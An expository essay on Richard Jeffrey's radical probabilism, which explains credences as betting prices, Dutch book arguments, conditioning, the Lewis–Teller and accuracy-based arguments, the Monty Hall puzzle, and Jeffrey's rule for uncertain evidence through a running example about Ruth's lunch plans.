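# Radical probabilism: changing beliefs without a fixed rule, and what this asks of agents that optimise

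## Degrees of belief, bets and choosing by expected value

Radical probabilism is a theory of rational belief that the Princeton philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out in the second half of the twentieth century. It is a Bayesian theory, which Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, loosely defines as any theory of non-deductive reasoning whose rules use the mathematics of probability. Jeffrey disagreed with most other Bayesians about how beliefs may change. In his view, a person's probabilities need not rest on anything she knows for certain, start from a privileged set of numbers, or change by a fixed rule. He still required coherence, meaning that her present beliefs must fit with one another and with what she expects to believe later.

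A small case shows why anyone would want such a theory. At noon Ruth is planning a lunch for the next day, and she puts the chance of rain at 40 percent. She then thinks for an hour without checking a forecast, talking to anyone or looking out of the window. At one o'clock she puts the chance at 60 percent. Perhaps she already knew that the wind had turned south-west and that the last few days with such a wind had ended wet, and only now put the two together. Or perhaps she dwelt on how miserable a wet lunch would be until rain came to seem likely.

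Most people would call the first change of mind reasonable and the second unreasonable, but it is hard to say why. The numbers are the same in both versions, and in neither has Ruth observed anything new since noon. If only a new observation could justify a change of belief, both changes would be unreasonable, and if nothing constrained such changes, neither would be. To explain the difference, we need an exact definition of degree of belief and of what it means for beliefs to fit together.

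### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) recommends these numbers as a richer way of recording a state of mind than plain yes or no, and uses bets to give them a meaning. Suppose your odds on there once having been life on Mars are 1 to 9. Then $1 seems to you the right price for a ticket worth $10 if there was life and nothing if there was not. Your credence is 1/10, since odds of m to n correspond to a probability of m/(m + n). If your odds on *intelligent* life are 1 to 999, the right price for the corresponding ticket is one cent. The right price is the sum at which you would as soon buy the ticket as sell it, and when the prize is $1, it equals your credence. At noon, Ruth's price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow is 40 cents.

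The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a short calculation to show why price and credence should match. If your credence in rain is x, the ticket pays you 1 with probability x and 0 with probability 1 − x. Its average payoff, weighted by your own probabilities, is x · 1 + (1 − x) · 0 = x, which seems to be the most you should pay for it.

Jeffrey grants that a real ticket on Martian life might be worth very little to you, because you could die before anyone settled the question. He answers that betting prices do make sense for horse races and lotteries, and that the laws of probability ought to be the same for planets as for ball games. He also grants that you may have no exact number in mind. Weisberg, writing in Toronto in February, could say only that the probability of snow the next day was above 0.05 and no more than 0.5. Some theories therefore replace the single number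 with a set of numbers. Exact credences are an idealisation, but a convenient one for studying how beliefs change.

### The laws of probability and a bet that cannot win

Credences obey the probability axioms if they meet three conditions, here in roughly Weisberg's form:

1. P(A), the probability of A, is never below 0 or above 1.
2. If A is bound to be true, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

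It follows from these that P(not A) must equal 1 − P(A), so Ruth's 0.4 for rain commits her to 0.6 for no rain. It also follows that if A implies B, A cannot be more probable than B, so nobody should think intelligent life on Mars is more likely than life of any kind there.

One reason for beliefs to obey these laws is that a person whose beliefs break them can accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose that at one o'clock Ruth would pay 60 cents for the rain ticket. She has not yet revised her price for the opposite ticket, which pays $1 if it does not rain, so she would still pay 60 cents for that too. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

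| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth pays for the two tickets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| The rain ticket pays her | $1.00 | $0 |
| The no-rain ticket pays her | $0 | $1.00 |
| Net result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

She loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Even a small error is enough. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the two credences are 0.51 each, and the agent pays $1.02 for a certain dollar. Ruth would also lose if she set her prices too low. At 40 cents apiece, the bookmaker would *buy* both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect a dollar. Because she is willing to buy or sell at her own prices, she avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1.

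The same method works against other violations of the third axiom. In *Coherence*, Skyrms describes a bookmaker who puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, one ounce on a similar contract for the horse Molly, and four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if *either* wins. A customer can buy the first two for two ounces, sell the bookmaker the third for four, and keep the difference whichever horse wins, and she can then repeat the trades. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of personal probability on such facts in 1937.

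### What the loss is evidence of

All this is weak as a warning about bookmakers. Ruth may never meet a bettor cunning enough to exploit her, and if she does she can decline to play. Skyrms even describes a case, which he himself calls absurd, where inconsistent prices would pay because you know that the only bettor you will ever face always takes the side of the bets that guarantees you a profit.

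Jeffrey and Skyrms both read the bookmaker as just a dramatic device. Whoever holds both tickets will get a dollar whatever the weather, so the pair is a dollar under another description. Yet Ruth would pay $1 for the dollar and $1.20 for the two tickets. On this reading, her mistake is to put two values on one thing, and she makes it even if she never meets a bookmaker. Skyrms finds this idea in the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held it absurd that a person's choice should depend on how someone presents the options. But Ramsey's own text gives this reading little support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he mentioned the possibility of a book only in passing, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant to show by it.

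I would not lean on Ramsey's authority here, and there is no need to.

The charge of double valuation bears on the case of the hour's thought. If Ruth had bought the no-rain ticket at noon and the rain ticket at one, each at her price at the time, she would have lost the same 20 cents, but she would at no time have valued a dollar at $1.20. Whether a Dutch book spread over time exposes the same fault is disputed.

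### Conditional probability

Ruth also has opinions about rain *on the supposition* that something else is so. Say that her noon credences, taking in tonight's barometer, are these:

| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No rain | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is also true:

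P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

For rain given a falling barometer that makes 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Jeffrey also treats a conditional probability as the price of a bet, one that the seller calls off with a full refund if the condition fails. Ruth's price for such a bet on rain, conditional on a falling barometer, should be 75 cents. We can check this by building the same bet from two ordinary tickets. One pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and her price for it is 30 cents. The other pays 75 cents if the barometer does not fall, and her price for it is 0.6 × 75 = 45 cents. Together the tickets cost 75 cents and pay the same as the conditional bet in every case. In general, if c is the price of the conditional bet, then c = P(A and B) + c · (1 − P(B)), so c = P(A and B) / P(B).

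Textbooks often treat the ratio as the definition of conditional probability, as Weisberg does at first. Jeffrey objects that it is a law connecting two kinds of judgment. If a point on the Earth's surface is chosen at random, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the ratio is 0/0. This disagreement makes little difference in Ruth's case.

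It matters much more that Ruth prices all of these tickets at noon. Skyrms takes up the philosopher Ian Hacking's point that an argument of this kind ties her conditional and unconditional credences together at a single time, and does not by itself settle what she should believe tomorrow if the barometer has fallen. Settling that requires a further principle about how credences should change.

### Utility and the choice of an act

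Both arguments assumed that the value of a package of bets is the sum of the values of its parts, which is often false for real goods. In Skyrms's example, a bet that pays a sow and a boar may be worth more to a farmer than the values of a bet that pays the sow and a bet that pays the boar, added together. A hundred pounds of gold may well be worth less to you than a hundred times the value of one pound. Skyrms therefore states the payoffs in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, instead of in gold or animals. He uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method, which gives the worst outcome in the situation utility 0 and the best utility 1. An outcome in between has utility x if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and getting the best outcome with probability x and the worst otherwise.

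The sums come out right in those units, but the Dutch book argument is then only as good as the theory of utility it relies on. Skyrms accepts this, and says that a critic who wants to make more than a superficial objection must attack that theory too. Ramsey had already connected the two in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, which drops his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

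The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome. A maximiser is an agent that chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose Ruth can hold her lunch in the garden or hire a hall. A dry lunch in the garden is the best outcome for her, a wet one is the worst, and the hall has a utility of 0.5 whatever the weather. We can assume that her choice of venue does not affect the rain.

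| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it does not | Expected utility at noon (rain 0.4) | Expected utility at one (rain 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At noon she should choose the garden, and at one o'clock the hall. Her preferences haven't changed, but the hour's thinking moved her credence past 0.5, the point at which the two acts have equal expected value, and this reversed the choice. The calculation doesn't depend on how she reached her new credence, so she should choose the hall whether she got there by remembering the wind or by brooding.

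### Priors

A prior is the set of probabilities that someone holds before a given change of belief. Ruth's noon credences are her prior for the hour of thought, and her one o'clock credences will be her prior for whatever change comes next. Some theories also posit a *fixed* prior, from which all of a person's later beliefs must derive.

A maximiser's choices depend on more of the prior than the probability of rain. Suppose a neighbour has the same utilities as Ruth and shares her noon credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in a falling barometer, but gives only 0.1 to the two together. His probability of rain given a falling barometer is then 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, while hers is 0.75. At noon, both would choose the garden. If they were asked at noon to choose *on the supposition* that the barometer falls, Ruth would take the hall, with an expected value of 0.5 against 0.25 for the garden, and he would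 stay in the garden, with 0.75 against 0.5 for the hall. Both are coherent and both maximise expected value, so the axioms do not favour either of them.

Jeffrey argues that statistics cannot settle your probabilities without judgment, using an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. About 49 percent of recorded births have been girls. Suppose a "goy" is a girl born before the year 2101 or a boy born from then on. Every girl so far has been a goy, so about 49 percent of recorded births have been goys too. If both figures carry over to the first child born in 2101, there is a 49 percent probability that the child will be a girl and a 49 percent probability that it will be a goy, which for that child means a boy. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 98. You have to decide which statistic to carry forward, and the figures don't determine the choice.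 Everyone chooses the same way, but Jeffrey insists that the choice is still a judgment. He makes a similar point about counting cases. Treating two heads, one head and no heads as equally likely results of two coin tosses is already a judgment of probability, and a bad one.

So Ruth's beliefs may be coherent at both noon and one o'clock, and she may choose correctly given her beliefs each time, but this doesn't settle whether she was right to change them. We still need to know which changes of belief are rational, and whether only a new observation can make them so.

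The other question is practical. What must an agent that maximises expected utility assume about its own later beliefs before it relies on them to make a choice? At noon, Ruth could pay for the garden tables at once or wait and decide at one o'clock. Waiting seems sensible if she expects to spend the hour putting together what she knows, but foolish if she expects to brood.

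## The classical view: change belief only by conditioning on what is learned

Classical Bayesians say that Ruth's credence in rain should not have changed during her hour of thought, because she observed nothing between noon and one o'clock. If the wind and the last few wet days are good grounds for 0.6, they were good grounds at noon too, and her mistake was to start at 0.4. On this view, a rational agent changes her beliefs only by conditioning on something she has learned. Jeffrey called this dogmatic probabilism, though the arguments for it are better than the name suggests.

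To condition on a proposition E is to replace one's credence in each proposition H with the old conditional probability P(H|E). At noon, Ruth's credence in rain was 0.4, and her conditional probability of rain given a falling barometer was 0.75. If she then sees the barometer fall, her credence in rain should rise to 0.75.

Four assumptions lie behind the rule:

1. Her credences obey the probability axioms at each time.
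2. She changes them only because of something she observes.
3. The observation makes her certain of a proposition E, and E covers everything she has learned.
4. Her probabilities conditional on E stay as they were, so that new P(H|E) = old P(H|E). This condition is known as rigidity.

Certainty and rigidity together imply conditioning. Once E has probability 1, new P(H) equals new P(H|E), which by rigidity equals old P(H|E). The argument therefore depends heavily on rigidity, which seems plausible enough. Seeing the barometer fall gives Ruth no reason to revise her opinion of how likely rain is *if* it falls. If she also noticed something relevant to that opinion, such as a crack in the instrument, then E left out part of what she learned, and she should condition on the fuller proposition.

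Another attraction of the rule is that people who start with the same beliefs and learn the same things in a different order end up with the same beliefs. Conditioning on E and then on F gives P(H | E and F), and so does conditioning on F and then on E. But none of this shows that it is a mistake to plan a different response to the barometer.

### The Lewis–Teller Dutch book

The best-known answer is a Dutch book with bets placed at two different times. According to Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022), the philosopher David Lewis proved the theorem in 1972 but did not publish it until 1999, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973, with Lewis's permission.

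Suppose Ruth is planning another lunch later in the month. This time she gives a falling barometer (E) a probability of 0.5, and rain (H) a probability of 0.6 conditional on E. But she plans to have a credence of only 0.4 in rain if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows this can make three trades with her.

| Trade | Ruth's result if the barometer falls | Ruth's result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
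| She buys a bet for $0.60 that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if the barometer does not fall | −$0.60 | $0 |
| If the barometer falls, she sells the bet back at her new price | +$0.40 | no trade |
| She buys a ticket for $0.10 that pays $0.20 if the barometer falls | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Every price is fair by Ruth's own credences at the time of the trade. The first two trades cost her 20 cents if the barometer falls and nothing if it doesn't, and the ticket on the barometer makes her total loss the same in both cases. In general, if the gap between her conditional probability and her planned credence is d, she loses d · P(E) whatever happens. If her planned credence were too high instead of too low, the bookmaker would swap sides in the first two trades and still sell her the ticket.

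If there is no gap, the scheme earns him nothing, and no other scheme can guarantee him a profit. Every bet that a coherent conditioner will accept, now or after learning E, has an average value of zero by her present credences. A set of bets that lost money in every case would have an average value below zero, so she will never accept one.

It matters that the bookmaker isn't exploiting inside information. Armendt, in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?*, describes him as someone who knows no more than the agent does. He does need to know as much as she does, though, and the argument relies on several things that Ruth may or may not have:

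- She must know the partition from which her evidence will come, meaning a list of propositions of which exactly one is true, and she must expect to learn which one it is.
- She must have a definite rule that gives her new credences for each member of the partition, and the bookmaker must know the rule when he makes the first trade. Rescorla notes that Lewis's proof does not cover someone who picks her new credences at random.
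- What she becomes certain of must be true.
- She must be willing to trade at her own prices on both occasions, and the combined loss must count against her, although some philosophers deny that rationality makes any demands across time.

The largest gap in the argument is its assumption that Ruth has a rule. If she doesn't know what she will think after seeing the barometer, the bookmaker doesn't know whether to sell her the first bet or buy it from her. The theorem shows that any rule other than conditioning exposes her to a sure loss, but it doesn't show that she must have a rule.

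Rescorla removes the requirement that the evidence be true. Suppose Ruth misreads the barometer and becomes certain that it has not fallen when it has. The bookmaker, who was waiting for her to learn E, does not buy the first bet back. If it then rains, she collects $1 on that bet and 20 cents on the ticket. She paid 70 cents for the two, so she gains 50 cents, and her loss is no longer certain. Scientists do sometimes become certain of something false, so Rescorla wanted a theorem that covers such cases. He proved that an agent who breaks the rule is still open to a sure loss.

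In Ruth's case, the bookmaker could sell her the bet and the ticket for 70 cents, then later buy both back at whatever price she then thinks fair. If she is certain that the barometer fell, she will take 40 cents for the bet and 20 for the ticket. If she is certain that it did not, she will value the bet at its 60-cent refund and the ticket at nothing. Either way she gets 60 cents and loses 10, whether or not she has read the barometer correctly. Rescorla later proved a similar theorem, and its converse, for evidence that had probability 0 beforehand, like the point on the equator in Jeffrey's example.

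### Better choices and more accurate beliefs

In 1976, Peter M. Brown gave an argument for conditioning that doesn't involve a bookmaker. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) describe his set-up in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. An agent will learn which member of a partition is true, revise her credences by some plan, and then choose the option with the highest expected utility by her new credences. Brown proved that no plan has higher expected utility, by her present credences, than conditioning.

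The proof is short. Write a\* for the option that a conditioner would choose on learning E, and a for the option that some other plan would lead to. By definition a\* has the highest expected utility by the probabilities conditional on E. In each possible world w within E, that conditional probability is P(w)/P(E). Multiplying through by P(E) gives

Σ P(w) · U(a\*, w) ≥ Σ P(w) · U(a, w), summing over the worlds in E.

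Summing these inequalities over the partition gives the expected utilities of the two plans. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) treats the result as a choice among updating rules, in which conditioning always does at least as well as the others and sometimes better than all of them.

Ruth's choice between the garden and the hall shows how conditioning can do better. If the barometer falls, her present conditional probability of rain is 0.6, so the garden has an expected utility of 0.4 and the hall 0.5. Her plan to adopt a credence of 0.4 would send her into the garden. She thinks there is an even chance that the barometer will fall, so she now expects the plan to lower her utility by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the planned credence and the conditional probability were closer together, the plan might make no difference in this decision. But in some other choice the best option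 would change at a probability between the two numbers, and she would expect the plan to do worse there. Pettigrew and Briggs also report this half of Brown's result, that for every plan other than conditioning there is some set of options on which the agent expects it to do strictly worse.

The next argument replaces practical utility with accuracy. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) assign each set of credences an epistemic utility, which depends on the credences and on how the world is. They prove that under certain conditions conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. The main condition is strict propriety, which requires that when expected accuracy is calculated with any coherent set of credences, that set scores higher than every other set.

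The Brier score is one measure that meets the condition. It is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Ruth now gives rain a probability of 0.6 on the supposition that the barometer falls. By that probability, a later credence of 0.6 in rain has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which is lower than for any other credence. For example, the expected penalty for a credence of 0.4 is 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28.

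Pettigrew and Briggs object that this argument gives Ruth's present credences great authority. It also assumes that she ought to maximise an expected value, which some decision theorists deny because they allow people to be more averse to risk. They therefore use a weaker principle, that she should not hold beliefs if some alternative is sure to be more accurate. They score a *strategy*, which consists of her credences now and her plan for later, by adding its inaccuracy at the two times. Given strict propriety and some technical conditions, they prove that every strategy that breaks the rule has an alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. That alternative combines coherent credences with a plan to condition, and no strategy of that kind has an alternative that is more accurate in every possible case.

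Ruth's strategy serves as a test case. She has credences of 0.3 in a falling barometer with rain, 0.2 in a falling barometer without rain, and 0.5 in no fall, and she plans to adopt a credence of 0.4 in rain if the barometer falls. A second person has credences of 0.235, 0.265 and 0.5 in the same three cases and plans to condition, so would put rain at 0.235/0.5 = 0.47 after a fall. The table adds up their Brier penalties over these three cases, before and after the barometer reading.

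| What happens | Ruth's penalty | The rival's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The barometer falls and it rains | 1.500 | 1.467 |
| The barometer falls and it does not rain | 1.300 | 1.287 |
| The barometer does not fall | 0.380 | 0.375 |

The rival is slightly more accurate in every row, but it differs from Ruth in its starting credences as well as its plan. If Ruth kept her present credences and planned 0.6 instead of 0.4, she would be more accurate if it rained after a fall and less accurate if it stayed dry. So the accuracy argument shows that her credences and plan are faulty in combination, but not which of them she should change.

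For the same reason, the argument supports something weaker than the textbook rule, on which, if Ruth had certain credences at noon and then learned only E, her credences now must equal her noon credences conditional on E. Pettigrew and Briggs think they have shown that she should plan to condition, and that her earlier and later credences should fit together. They do not think it follows that she must keep to the earlier ones once she has had them. They compare someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes his mind, and sells them to a friend in the afternoon for slightly less. He would certainly have been richer if he had never bought them, but it is not irrational to change one's mind.

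Expected accuracy alone doesn't show that Ruth must condition when the evidence comes, either. Greaves and Wallace show which plan looks best at noon. We have to add that she ought to carry out that plan, or that she ought still to judge by her noon credences. Pettigrew and Briggs doubt the second claim, because her noon credences don't take account of the evidence she has received since.

The best-supported form of the classical view is a rule about plans. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the rule and its conditions. If your evidence will come from a particular partition, you already have credences in all its members, and you have a plan for what to believe on learning each one, then each plan should match your present probabilities conditional on that member, wherever these exist.

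### Conditioning on the wrong proposition

You can easily break those conditions without noticing. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two, and you think each door is equally likely to have the car. You pick door 1. Monty Hall, the host, knows where the car is and opens door 3 to show a goat. If you condition on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each get a probability of 1/2, and there is no reason to switch. But your first pick had a 1/3 chance of being right, and the host could have shown you a goat either way, so switching wins two times out of three.

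Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, locate the mistake in the set of possibilities. The "naive space" for this puzzle has just three worlds, one for each position of the car. Their "sophisticated space" also includes what the host would do in each of them. If the car is behind door 2 he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3 he has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1 he has a choice, and we can call the probability that he then opens door 3 q. The probability that the car is behind door 1, given that he *opens* door 3, is

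(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

If he chooses at random, q is 1/2 and the answer is 1/3, so you should switch. No value of q makes naive conditioning right for both doors. It gives 1/2 whichever door he opens, which is correct for door 3 only if q is 1, meaning that he opens door 3 whenever he can. But if q is 1 and he opens door 2, the car is certain to be behind door 3.

The naive method requires a condition that statisticians call "coarsening at random". For a set of worlds U, the probability of *observing* U must be the same in every world in U. Otherwise the observation carries more information than the fact that U is true. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely.

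A classical Bayesian can accept all of this. You learned that the host opened door 3, and conditioning on that proposition gives the right answer. Conditioning only on "the car is not behind door 3" leaves out part of the evidence, which violates the third assumption. Also, "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" do not form a partition, since both are true if the car is behind door 1.

However, getting the proposition right may require probabilities that nobody has. You need a probability for what the host does when he has a choice, and the usual version of the puzzle doesn't supply one. In another case that Grünwald and Halpern discuss, a lost soldier called Judy Benjamin hears over the radio that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. To condition properly, she would have needed probabilities beforehand for every message headquarters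 might have sent. She almost certainly wouldn't have had them, and may not have known she needed them until the radio came on.

### Uncertain evidence and a larger space

The classical view is harder to apply to evidence that leaves a person certain of nothing she can put into words. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may come to think it is probably green without being sure, and Jeffrey devised a different rule for such cases. Defenders of the classical view reply that she did become certain of how the cloth looked to her, so she should add such sensory reports to her set of possibilities and condition on the one she received.

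Lewis had a reply of this kind. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) quotes him as saying that his advice to condition was for an idealised subject who never mistakes her evidence, while Jeffrey's was for fallible people who can't live up to that. On this account, he and Jeffrey did not disagree. But if conditioning in a larger space is meant to describe how anyone changes her beliefs, we need to know which changes it can cover.

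The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this in 1982. Let P be the old credences and P′ the new ones, over a set of possibilities ω. Their theorem, in the form that Huttegger gives it, says that some larger space exists in which P′ comes from P by conditioning if and only if there is a number B such that

P′(ω) ≤ B · P(ω) for every ω.

With finitely many possibilities, this amounts to saying that nothing with probability 0 before the change may have a positive probability after it.

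If the change comes from conditioning on a proposition S in a larger space, the probability of "ω and S" there cannot exceed P(ω). Dividing by P(S) gives P′(ω) ≤ P(ω)/P(S), so the bound holds with B = 1/P(S). Conversely, if the bound holds, we can add a proposition S whose probability given ω is P′(ω)/(B · P(ω)), which is at most 1. Conditioning on S then gives exactly P′.

We can do this for Ruth's hour of thought. Her credence in rain went from 0.4 to 0.6, so let S have probability 0.9 if it will rain and 0.4 if it will not. The probability of S is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the probability of rain given S is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, which matches her new credence.

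The calculation doesn't help us judge her, because it used only her credences before and after, and these are the same whether she remembered the wind or brooded. S doesn't stand for any thought or sensation she had, and she had no credence in it at noon. Halving its two probabilities to 0.45 and 0.2 would produce the same change. Huttegger accepts that such propositions are formal idealisations, which need not belong to the agent's own set of possibilities. Grünwald and Halpern draw a similar contrast between Diaconis and Zabell's work and their own. Diaconis and Zabell ask whether *some* larger space would produce the change, whereas in the Monty Hall puzzle the larger space is fixed by what the host would really do.

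Huttegger gets a stricter test by considering all the credences an agent might end up with, not just the ones she did. A single larger space can represent all these possible changes if and only if her present credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. If brooding could only raise Ruth's credence in rain from 0.4 to either 0.6 or 0.8, no weighted average of the later values would equal 0.4. Huttegger takes such a failure as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that the agent hasn't learned anything. If brooding might equally have left her at 0.2, a weighted average could equal 0.4 and a suitable larger space would exist, even though she had only brooded and hadn't conditioned on anything.

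## Jeffrey's rule: changing belief on uncertain evidence

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis of the Dutch book) claimed that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. He thought that a belief is probable only in relation to evidence. If that evidence is itself merely probable, it needs evidence of its own, and so on. Lewis ended the regress in sense experience. Ruth may be wrong that there is a green cloth in front of her, but in his view she can't be wrong that something looks green to her now.

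Jeffrey doubted that anyone could state the certainties that this requires. In a chapter called *Decision*, he recalls how he and his wife realised that a man on Broadway was Mayor Dinkins. They saw police and cameramen, they knew an election was coming, the man shook hands with them and someone gave them badges. By the end they had no doubt, but they could not have described the sensations that convinced them. Even the things they could describe were open to doubt, since the people in uniform might have been actors. The online essay *Radical Probabilism* makes the same point in an imaginary dialogue, where a classical Bayesian sees a cloth in dim light and looks for something about it that he is certain of. He considers the cloth, then the light on his retinas, then the response of his rods and cones, and finds he can't be certain of any of them. He can be sure that he had some experience,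 but conditioning on that would not make him 80 percent confident that the cloth is red.

Lewis's regress argument is also weaker if a credence is a price. Ruth can be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket on green without being certain of anything else. But she still needs to know how to adjust her other prices when that one changes.

### The cloth by candlelight

Jeffrey's answer comes from an example in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. An observer, here called Ruth, looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and gets the impression that it is green, though it might be blue or, less probably, violet. She also has a view on whether the cloth will sell the next day, and she thinks violet cloth sells best.

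| Colour | Credence before | Credence after | Credence in a sale, given the colour | Share of sale before | Share of sale after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Her credence in a sale falls from 0.56 to 0.42, although she has not become certain of any colour.

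The calculation uses only the probability axioms and rigidity. Let P be her old credences, Q her new ones, and C₁, C₂ and so on the members, or cells, of a partition. By the axioms, her new credence in any proposition A is

Q(A) = Σ Q(A|Cᵢ) · Q(Cᵢ), summing over the cells.

If rigidity holds for every cell, we can put the old P(A|Cᵢ) in place of Q(A|Cᵢ):

Q(A) = Σ P(A|Cᵢ) · Q(Cᵢ).

This is Jeffrey's rule, and changing belief by it is called Jeffrey conditioning. Conversely, anyone who applies the rule to every proposition leaves her probabilities conditional on each cell unchanged. If one cell's probability goes to 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. According to *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Jeffrey considered the rule and his version of decision theory his two most important contributions to philosophy.

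Jeffrey called his rule probability kinematics, after the branch of mechanics that treats rods and gears as rigid and ignores the forces that might bend them. He meant the comparison to include its limits, since conditional probabilities stay rigid only under normal conditions, just as a bridge holds only up to its load limit. Even under those conditions, some conditional probabilities have to change. Ruth's credence in a sale given violet remains 0.8, but her credence in violet given a sale has to fall from 0.32/0.56 = 0.57 to 0.04/0.42 = 0.10.

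Jeffrey's rule is also useful when the evidence is clear but falls outside the space of possibilities being considered. Caprio and Gong (2021), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, retell a case from Diaconis and Zabell. A hospital plans to try a new operation three times, and a colleague reports that another hospital had 80 successes in 100 attempts. The report isn't an event in the space of possible results for the three trials, so the staff can't condition on it, but it is relevant to how many of the three will succeed. If they treat their trials as a random sample of three from the other hospital's hundred, they should give probabilities of about 0.007, 0.094, 0.391 and 0.508 to zero, one, two and three successes. The report gives them no information about order, so they still consider a lone failure equally likely to come first, second or third. Jeffrey's rule then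 determines the remaining probabilities. For example, the probability that only the first operation fails is 0.391/3, or about 0.13.

### A Dutch book and its premise

That derivation depended entirely on rigidity, so we may ask why Ruth should respect it. Armendt published a Dutch book argument for Jeffrey's rule in 1980, and Skyrms developed the subject further in 1987. A simple version of the argument adapts the Lewis–Teller scheme.

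Suppose Ruth's credence in a sale given violet is 0.8, and she knows it will be 0.6 after she looks at the cloth. Before she looks, a bookmaker sells her a bet on a sale, conditional on violet, for 80 cents. Afterwards he buys an identical bet from her for 60 cents, so she loses 20 cents if the cloth is violet. As in the earlier scheme, a ticket bought in advance makes the loss certain. The ticket pays 20 cents if the cloth is violet and costs her 8 cents, because her credence in violet before she looks is still 0.4. She ends up 8 cents poorer whatever the colour.

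The bookmaker only has to know that her conditional price will fall, not what she will think about the colour. If he doesn't know how far it will fall, he can sell her the ticket on violet after she looks, when he can see both prices. Her loss is then smaller, but still certain unless she has ruled violet out.

However, like the Lewis–Teller argument, this one condemns only a shift that someone can foresee. Suppose half of all violet cloths shimmer by candlelight, and that these sell with probability 0.9, against 0.7 for the dull ones. Ruth's present 0.8 is the average of the two. She can't tell whether looking will send her up or down, and she *ought* to move when she sees whether the cloth shimmers. To get from the bets to Jeffrey's rule, we need the further premise that her experience bears only on the partition. In this case,

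P(sale | violet, and she has this experience) = P(sale | violet),

and the same must hold for green and blue. Put the other way round, violet cloths that will sell must be as likely to give her this experience as violet cloths that won't. Grünwald and Halpern reach a condition of this kind when they ask whether Jeffrey's rule in the naive space matches conditioning in the sophisticated one. They find that it does only under a generalised form of coarsening at random.

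*Radical Probabilism* oversimplifies the lesson of the Dutch book when it says that if you know how you are going to update, your update should be rigid. Ruth can know exactly what she would think on seeing a shimmer and still be right to break rigidity over the three colours. Her change of belief is rigid over a finer partition that combines colour with shimmer.

Rigidity isn't enough to protect her either. If she knew that looking at any cloth would make her more confident that it was green, she could keep all her conditional credences fixed and still lose for certain. This is because Jeffrey's rule does not by itself guarantee the martingale condition, which is that her present credence equals her present expectation of her later credence.

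### Why the order matters

Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of two updates can change the result, whereas conditioning on two propositions gives the same result in either order. In an example from *Radical Probabilism*, A and B are each 50 percent likely and tend to go together. One experience leads you to set B at 60 percent, and another leads you to set A at 60 percent.

| | A and B | A without B | B without A | Neither |
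|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credences | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Set B to 60%, then A to 60% | 41.5% | 18.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Set A to 60%, then B to 60% | 41.5% | 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
| Multiply the odds on each by 3:2, in either order | 43% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

If you raise B first, A rises from 50 to 52 percent because the two go together, so you then need to raise A only from 52 to 60. If you raise A first, you have to raise it from 50, and B then gets the smaller increase. The final credence in B is 61.5 percent if you start with B and 60 percent if you start with A.

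The effect is much stronger when both experiences concern the same partition. If you set your credence in green to 0.8 after one look and then to 0.3 after a second, you end up at 0.3, as if the first look had never happened. If the looks came in the opposite order, you would end up at 0.8.

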